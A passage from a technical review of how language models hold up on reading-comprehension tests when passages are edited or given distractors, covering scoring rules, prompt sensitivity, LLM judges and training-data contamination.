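| Falcon, 40 billion | 69.7 → 62.8 (−9.8%) | 38.7 → 36.9 (−4.7%) |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On the SQuAD 1.1 questions, GPT-4o lost 17 of its correct answers, as many as OLMo, a much smaller open model.

The 28.28% loss was the smaller Falcon model's, and it is large mainly because that model's starting score was so low. Falcon lost 41 right answers on 442 questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost 41 on the same questions, but its loss was 12.2% because it started with more than twice as many right answers. Falcon was also an odd model to test on SQuAD 2.0, since a program that always abstained would have scored 51% on this set.

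Results from HotpotQA give a better idea of how typical edits affect language models, because Wu and colleagues didn't select those questions based on whether models failed them. When they replaced the paragraphs containing the necessary facts with later revisions, the performance of ten language models fell by between 0.1% and 2.4%.

The paper's figures also changed between versions. In an earlier version, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) reported that revised passages lowered the performance of thirteen language models by an average of 11% to 13% on each part of AdversarialQA. The 2026 version leaves out AdversarialQA, and most of the drops on the remaining datasets are smaller. On DROP, a dataset of questions that often require arithmetic, the drop for a small Llama model went from 43% to 10%. The AdversarialQA figures are therefore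 hard to rely on.

### Could people still answer?

An edit can damage a passage so badly that nobody could answer the question. To check for this, annotators read 210 revised SQuAD 2.0 passages on which at least one encoder had begun to fail. Two people answered each question, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators got 86% right.

The annotators failed on 29 items. At least 26 of these were unanswerable questions, which Wu and colleagues think people might also have missed with the original passage. This is reassuring about the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set, where every question has an answer, but less so about the SQuAD 2.0 set, where half the questions are unanswerable and GPT-4o lost only 5 points. The paper describes human performance as stable, but nobody answered the same questions with the unaltered passages, which was also true of Bhuiya and colleagues' study.

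### Distractors and paraphrases on the same dataset

Wu and colleagues also tested artificial changes to SQuAD 1.1, which allow a fairly direct comparison between adding a distractor and changing the wording. One change added an AddSent-style sentence at the start of the passage, and another paraphrased the whole passage. The table gives the share of its score that each model lost.

| Model | Distractor sentence | Whole passage paraphrased |
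|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The distractor lowered scores more than the paraphrase did for 27 of the 29 models compared; the exceptions were two Gemma models. Swapping neighbouring words, deleting words or inserting random ones each lowered GPT-3.5's score by only about 1%, although such edits make a passage unpleasant to read. Adding one sentence lowered it by nine times as much, a difference that is hard to explain by added length or altered wording.

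Annotators often couldn't answer the items on which the distractor had made GPT-3.5 fail, so Wu and colleagues doubt their own distractor figures. If half of GPT-3.5's loss came from faulty items, the remaining loss would be 4.6%, not much more than its loss from paraphrasing. Jia and Liang's distractors are better evidence on this point because people had corrected and checked them.

### What a 2023 paraphrase test found

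An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2023), paraphrased SQuAD 1.1 passages by translating them into another language and back into English, using twelve languages in turn. RoBERTa-Large's F1 fell by between 1.6% (Spanish) and 20.1% (Hindi). The drop was less than 2.5% for each of six European languages, so the larger drops probably reflect poor translation more than a weakness in reading.

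People then examined 247 of the questions that RoBERTa had begun to get wrong. Only 53 met the researchers' standard, which required that a person could still answer correctly. One of the paper's examples asks when the Harvard president Joseph Willard died. The original passage mentions another professor's death in 1803 and says that Willard died "a year later, in 1804". The paraphrase still says that Willard died a year later, but gives 1804 as the year a battle over the successors broke out. RoBERTa answered 1803. A person can still work out the right year, but now has to add one to 1803 instead of copying the answer from the passage.

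The final test set contains 158 such failures. On these, five models other than RoBERTa lost between 41.5% and 50.2% of their F1. RoBERTa lost 85.1%, but that figure means little because the set was selected using RoBERTa's errors. The other five models' losses are inflated for the same reason as those on the Wikipedia challenge sets.

Faulty items inflate them further. GPT-3.5 chose the final questions, and in an earlier trial only 69% of its choices were suitable. If 31% of the final questions were faulty and the most robust model, ALBERT, missed all of them, they could account for up to 29 of the 38 points it lost. The paper concludes that such systems are "still far away from real language understanding", but a question set selected this way can't show how often they fail on a reworded passage.

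### Edits that change the answer

In the tests so far, the right answer has stayed the same, so a robust model should ignore the change. But a model that ignored every change would get a perfect score on these tests and still be very bad at reading comprehension. Contrast sets test the opposite ability, because an expert edits each item slightly in a way that usually changes the right answer, and the model has to respond to the edit. For example, if someone changed the year of Willard's death in the passage to 1805, a model that still answered 1804 would fail.

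Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. Their main measure, consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every version of an example right. Gupta and colleagues measured the consistency of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, with eight solved examples in the prompt, on datasets for reading comprehension and several other language tasks.

Flan-T5's consistency was far below its ordinary score on the unedited items. Asking it to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. It was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four datasets, including two reading tests, Quoref and ROPES. On two others, DROP and BoolQ, its consistency didn't improve as much as its ordinary score. Flan-T5 had been trained on the ordinary training data for every dataset but one, so unfamiliarity with the tasks can't explain its failures.

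Part of the gap, however, comes from how consistency is calculated. If a model gets each version right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its consistency on a set of k versions is pᵏ. At 90% accuracy and four versions, that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a model with no particular trouble noticing edits would still appear to fall 24 points. Accuracy on the edited items avoids this problem. Of the fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the one that did best on the contrast set for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, scored 79.3% there, 9.9 points below its clean score. Small edits that change the answer therefore do cause additional errors.

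Two newer models, Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5. All three date from 2023 or earlier. A current model that scored well on AddSent might be telling the decoy apart from the answer, or it might be repeating an answer learned in training. Researchers couldn't tell which from AddSent alone, but they could by also editing the answer sentence in the same passages.

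## How much do scoring, prompting and prior exposure to the data change the result?

Scoring, prompting and prior exposure to the data can each change a score by as much as a distractor does. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised text-davinci-003's F1 on clean SQuAD 1.1 passages by 21 points, and adding a distractor then lowered it by 17. A scoring rule can make a correct reply look like a large loss in score, or hide a model's uncertainty between the answer and the decoy. The effect of prior exposure is harder to measure, and it can make the drop from a distractor larger or smaller.

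### Three replies to one question

For Jia and Liang's quarterback question, the reference answer is "John Elway" and the distractor names Jeff Dean. A chat model might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Inclusion match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII was John Elway." | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| "John Elway, not Jeff Dean." | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| "John Elway or Jeff Dean." | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

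If a reply of n words contains both words of the reference, its precision is 2/n and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 4 / (n + 2)

The full sentence has 11 words without its article and scores 4/13. F1 penalizes wordiness, so this correct sentence scores lower than a hedged reply that gives both names. Inclusion match ignores wordiness, but it gives full credit to hedged replies and even to the wrong answer "Jeff Dean, not John Elway". It gives no credit to "Elway" unless an annotator marked the surname alone as an answer.

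These quirks matter most when the distractor changes how a model phrases its answer. Suppose a model answers "John Elway" on the clean passage and "John Elway, not Jeff Dean" on the altered one. The second answer is still correct and explicitly rules out the decoy, yet its F1 is 43 points lower. If the model instead answers "John Elway or Jeff Dean", it has failed to rule out the decoy, but inclusion match records no drop.

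If a model's answers are equally wordy on clean and altered passages, its drop looks smaller, because a model that earns only 0.6 for a right answer loses only 0.6 when it gets one wrong. This probably happened in Chen and colleagues' zero-shot tests. Text-davinci-003 lost 11 points with no solved example, 17 with one and 22 with three. On clean passages, its exact match was 24 points below its F1 with no example and 12 points below with three, which means that many zero-shot replies had the right words and some extra ones. As a share of the clean score, the losses are 17%, 20% and 24%, so much of the zero-shot prompt's apparent advantage disappears, though not all of it.

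### Checking inclusion match by hand

Wu and colleagues switched to inclusion match for chat models because their replies often did not follow an instruction to give "only the shortest continuous span". They checked the rule by reading 468 replies and found that it was correct for 99.8% of the replies it had marked right and 95.1% of those it had marked wrong.

Only two splits of the 468 replies fit these percentages. The rule marked either 427 right and 41 wrong, or 407 right and 61 wrong. The 95.1% therefore comes from two or three mistakes among the 41 or 61 replies marked wrong, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. Even so, the effect on a measured drop is probably small. If 5% of the replies marked wrong are really right, a clean score of 90 should be 90.5 and a score of 75 with a distractor should be about 76.2, which reduces the drop from 15 points to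 about 14.

The check is less reassuring for AddSent. Wu and colleagues mainly tested edited Wikipedia passages, which seldom contain a planted rival answer, so probably few of the replies they read named two candidates. Every altered AddSent passage does contain a rival answer, so a model can hedge by giving both.

Their rule for abstention has a similar weakness. It counts a reply as an abstention if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "unanswerable", "it is not possible" and "passage does not". For the question about the 1937 whaling treaty, the reply "The passage does not say, but it was probably the Bald Eagle Protection Act" would earn full credit as an abstention.

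### How far scores vary between prompts

Chen and colleagues also reported the standard deviation across their three prompts, shown here for text-davinci-003's F1 on SQuAD 1.1.

| Solved examples | Clean | With distractor | Drop in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 ± 9.8 | 55.6 ± 10.0 | 11.3 |
| One | 88.2 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 2.0 | 17.4 |
| Three | 89.6 ± 0.4 | 68.0 ± 0.9 | 21.6 |

Zero-shot scores vary between prompts by nearly as much as they drop when distractors are added. A tester who took the clean score from one prompt and the distractor score from another could easily find no drop, or twice the real one. The true spread may be wider, because Chen and colleagues chose the three best-performing prompts from a larger collection.

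A large spread in the scores doesn't have to mean a large spread in the drop. If C is a prompt's clean score and D its score with a distractor, then

Var(C − D) = Var(C) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(C, D)

If a prompt that lowers one score lowers the other equally, the zero-shot drop would vary by only a fraction of a point between prompts. If a prompt's effects on the two scores were unrelated, the drop would vary by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues give no scores for individual prompts, but another of their tests suggests that the effects are mostly shared. When they changed the answer's position in the passage without adding a distractor, the zero-shot mean only moved from 67.6 to 67.5, although scores varied as much between prompts as before. Unrelated effects would probably have moved the mean by several points. The 11-point drop is therefore probably real, even though the level of the zero-shot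 scores means little.

The published spreads also contain what must be a copying error. Nine of the ten spreads listed for text-davinci-001's zero-shot F1 scores are identical to those for text-davinci-002 with one example.

Examples in the prompt can also change the size of the drop. On their challenge set from SQuAD 1.1, Wu and colleagues gave models two solved pairs, each showing an original passage and its edited version. Mistral's relative loss fell from 13.2% to 6.7%, while that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 9.1% to 21.1%. OLMo's loss fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, but only because its score fell more on the original passages (from 90.2 to 76.5) than on the edited ones (from 82.9 to 76.1). Judged by the drop alone, OLMo became more robust, even though it did worse on both sets of passages.

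Unlike AddSent, which alters the passage, the 2023 benchmark PromptBench alters only the instruction, for example with misspellings, substituted words or irrelevant strings. Its datasets include SQuAD 2.0. Several of its attacks search for the changes that lower the score most, so its results are closer to a worst case than to the ordinary variation between sensible prompts. A drop in score also doesn't show that a model misread the passage.

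### Does a better judge remove the problem?

Some of the variation between prompts comes from scoring, because different prompts produce differently worded replies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompts per benchmark. They scored replies both by the usual rules and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each reply with the reference answer.

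The benchmark closest to SQuAD was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories and normally uses word-overlap F1. For each pair of prompts, the researchers measured how similarly the two prompts ranked four models, with 1 meaning the same order. The average was 0.59 with F1 and 0.87 with a language model as judge. On maths problems, where the usual scoring rule already recognised equivalent expressions, the average was about 0.96 with either method, so a careful rule can rank models as consistently as a language model does.

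Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may come more from scoring than from the models, but their human check supports a weaker claim. Annotators graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 NarrativeQA questions, and the verdict was the same under all twelve prompts for only 66% of the questions. Averages can stay steady because changes in verdict cancel out, but a tester who looks at which questions a model gets wrong after a distractor is added will find some that it would also have gotten wrong under a different prompt without the distractor.

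The judge also adds variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers who replace a rigid rule with a judge need to measure how sensitive the judge is to its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are far too few for a reliable rate, and these judges had to pick the better of two responses, which depends more on taste than checking a reply against "John Elway" does. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on a set of science questions, every model's average accuracy changed by less than one point.

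For distractor tests, the judge's instructions should name the decoy and state that a reply giving both the decoy and the correct answer is wrong. Otherwise, a lenient judge could accept such replies, which is also the main fault of inclusion match.

### One AddSent file, several AddSent scores

Two studies can report different quantities as the AddSent score even if they use the same prompt and scoring rule. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 rows in the AddSent file. The notes to its loading script, *squad adversarial*, describe a worst-case rule that depends on the model under test. That rule can't be built into a fixed file, so the tester has to apply it by running the model on every version of a question.

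Studies have handled this differently:

| Study | AddSent items | How they combined the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | 1,000 questions, 213 with no distractor | Worst version of each question |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3,560 rows, 1,000 with no distractor | Very likely a plain average |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2,560 rows, all with a distractor | Very likely a plain average |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not stated | Not stated |

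The evidence for Gupta and colleagues' rule is that their best scores on AddSent and AddOneSent differ by only 0.9 points. The worst-version rule produced a ten-point gap among the 2017 models.

The choice could matter a great deal. The 2,560 altered rows cover 787 questions, or about 3.25 versions each, so a plain average also gives more weight to questions with more surviving distractors. Suppose a model answers 84.1% of the altered rows correctly, treating F1 as a share of right answers. If its failures always affect every version of a question together, its worst-version score on those questions is also about 84. If its failures are independent, the score is about 0.841^3.25, or 57%. Adding back the 213 unaltered questions at the clean score of 93.8 gives a range of

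0.787 × 57 + 0.213 × 93.8 ≈ 65 to 0.787 × 84.1 + 0.213 × 93.8 ≈ 86

Under the 2017 rule, the best of the nineteen fine-tuned models might therefore have lost between 8 and 29 points, rather than the published 9.7. The equivalent range for the 2017 models is 20 to 47, and their average of 36.4 is somewhat above the middle because different versions of a question tend to mislead a model together. The best model's true loss is probably also somewhere inside its range. That would still be well below ReasoNet's loss of 42 points, but models have likely improved less since 2017 than the published scores suggest.

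AddOneSent avoids the problem because it has one altered version per question. Once a tester removes the 1,000 clean rows, the plain average is the right score.

### Which models practised on these questions?

A model may have trained on the test's data before it is prompted. One way this happens is through instruction-tuning collections, which turn existing datasets into written instructions. FLAN, the collection behind Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, has separate sets of templates for SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues reproduce six templates for each, and all six for SQuAD 2.0 include an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when there is no answer.

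This helps explain why Flan-T5-XXL did so much better when Slobodkin and colleagues' prompt used the word "unanswerable" than when it asked for "IDK". The better prompt nearly matched the templates in the FLAN collection, so the Flan models' high abstention rates are closer to fine-tuned results than to evidence of how a model handles an unfamiliar instruction.

T0, another early instruction-tuned model, was trained on harder questions. Its developers list AdversarialQA among its training datasets, and they also trained an extended version on SQuAD 2.0. T0's training had therefore included this kind of question before Yuan et al. tested it on AdversarialQA, but it still scored 16 points below a T5 model of the same size fine-tuned on SQuAD.

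These instruction-tuning collections normally use a dataset's training questions, while AddSent comes from the development set. A model tuned on them has probably learned the format, and perhaps the habit of matching words, without having seen the test answers. Gupta and colleagues looked for a model without this exposure and chose Mistral-7B because its release information indicated that its instruction data didn't include the standard training sets. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored below 85 F1 on ordinary reading questions, so it did not meet their threshold for stress testing.

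### Searching the training data for the test

Test questions can also enter a model's pretraining text, because SQuAD has been on the web since 2016 and its passages come from Wikipedia. Meta searched Llama 3's pretraining data for such questions, largely following the method in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh et al., 2024).

Meta looked for runs of eight tokens that a test item shares with the training text, and counted the item as contaminated if such runs covered more than a threshold share of it. It estimated the gain from contamination as the model's score on all the items minus its score on the uncontaminated ones. It set the threshold separately for each dataset, at the level that produced the largest significant gain.

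For SQuAD, the results table lists 0% contamination and a gain of 0.0 for all three model sizes. The estimated gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was between 26 and 41 points. The SQuAD text could still have been in the training data despite the 0% figure. Meta reports that low thresholds flagged a lot of SQuAD but showed no gain in score, and suggests that either exposure didn't help or the search needed runs longer than eight tokens.

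SQuAD's format makes the second explanation plausible. Most of the text in an item is a Wikipedia paragraph, which will be in a model's training data whether or not the question is. If the search flags items mainly because of their paragraphs, the flagged items will include both questions that were in the training data and questions that weren't, and any gain from training on the questions would be hard to detect. Checking the question and answer separately from the paragraph would be more informative. The published results also don't cover Adversarial SQuAD, so they don't establish whether its distractors were in the training data.

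Singh and colleagues' overview includes contamination estimates for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, on ten datasets including SQuAD 2.0. Across these datasets, estimated contamination ranged from 20% to 85%, and its estimated effect on scores ranged from −0.6 to 4.4 points. The overview gives no separate figures for SQuAD 2.0.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence of exposure on other tests. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Marking every reproduced item wrong across all 20 benchmarks lowered the model's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four.

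SQuAD was not one of the 20. The most similar was DROP, where the models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of the test. These figures are encouraging, but they probably understate how much the models remembered, because an item counted only if the model reproduced the complete question, its context and the answer. A model could easily remember a short answer without being able to recite a paragraph. The same method would suit AddSent, because a sentence like the one about Jeff Dean's jersey number is unlikely to appear anywhere except in the dataset and in writing about it.

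### Why exposure can widen a drop or hide one

Suppose a model has not seen any of the test and correctly answers 85% of clean questions and 75% of those with a distractor. The table shows the effect of different ways of memorising 40% of the items.

| What the model remembers | Clean | With distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Clean items, but only if the passage is unchanged | 91 | 75 | 16 |
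| The answer, whatever the passage contains | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| The altered items only | 85 | 85 | 0 |

In the second row, the clean score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. The distractor disrupts the memory, so the model has to rely on reading again. Six of the 16 points lost come from the inflated clean score, and a critic could mistake them for extra fragility. In the third row, the question alone is enough for the model to recall the answer, so the same amount of exposure makes the model look more robust than it is.

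The last row is an extreme case, because a model that remembers an altered item would probably do better on its clean version too. But training can also hide a drop even if the model remembers no answers. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF, for example, apparently learned to avoid the stock names. TextFlint reuses those names, so a model that has seen enough passages from either test could learn to avoid them on both.

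### What a comparable re-evaluation has to report

The 787 altered AddOneSent passages and their clean versions are enough for a fair test if the prompt and settings stay the same. The tester should report how many answers went from right to wrong (L) and how many from wrong to right (G), because these counts determine both the drop and its uncertainty:

drop = (L − G) / n

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

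If a model loses 30 right answers and gains 10 on a test of 800 questions, its score drops 2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.8. If a tester published only the two overall scores, say 93.0 and 90.5, readers would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard error would then be about 1.4, and the same drop would look like noise.

The report should give the drop in score for each of several prompts, print the prompts in full, and state whether the model reasoned before answering. It should score replies by F1, for comparison with older work, and also use a judge model or a person to mark hedged answers wrong. It should also count the new errors in which the model gives the decoy as its answer. Someone should check a sample of replies by hand, both with and without distractors, since distractors can change how a model words its reply.

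Two further runs would help detect prior exposure. One would ask the questions without the passages, to find which answers the model already knows. The other would replace the stock names and move the distractor, to show whether the model had only learned to recognise AddSent's own sentences. Publishing every reply would let others rescore the results under a different rule without paying to run the model again. They could do this even after the developer had withdrawn the model, as eventually happens to many.
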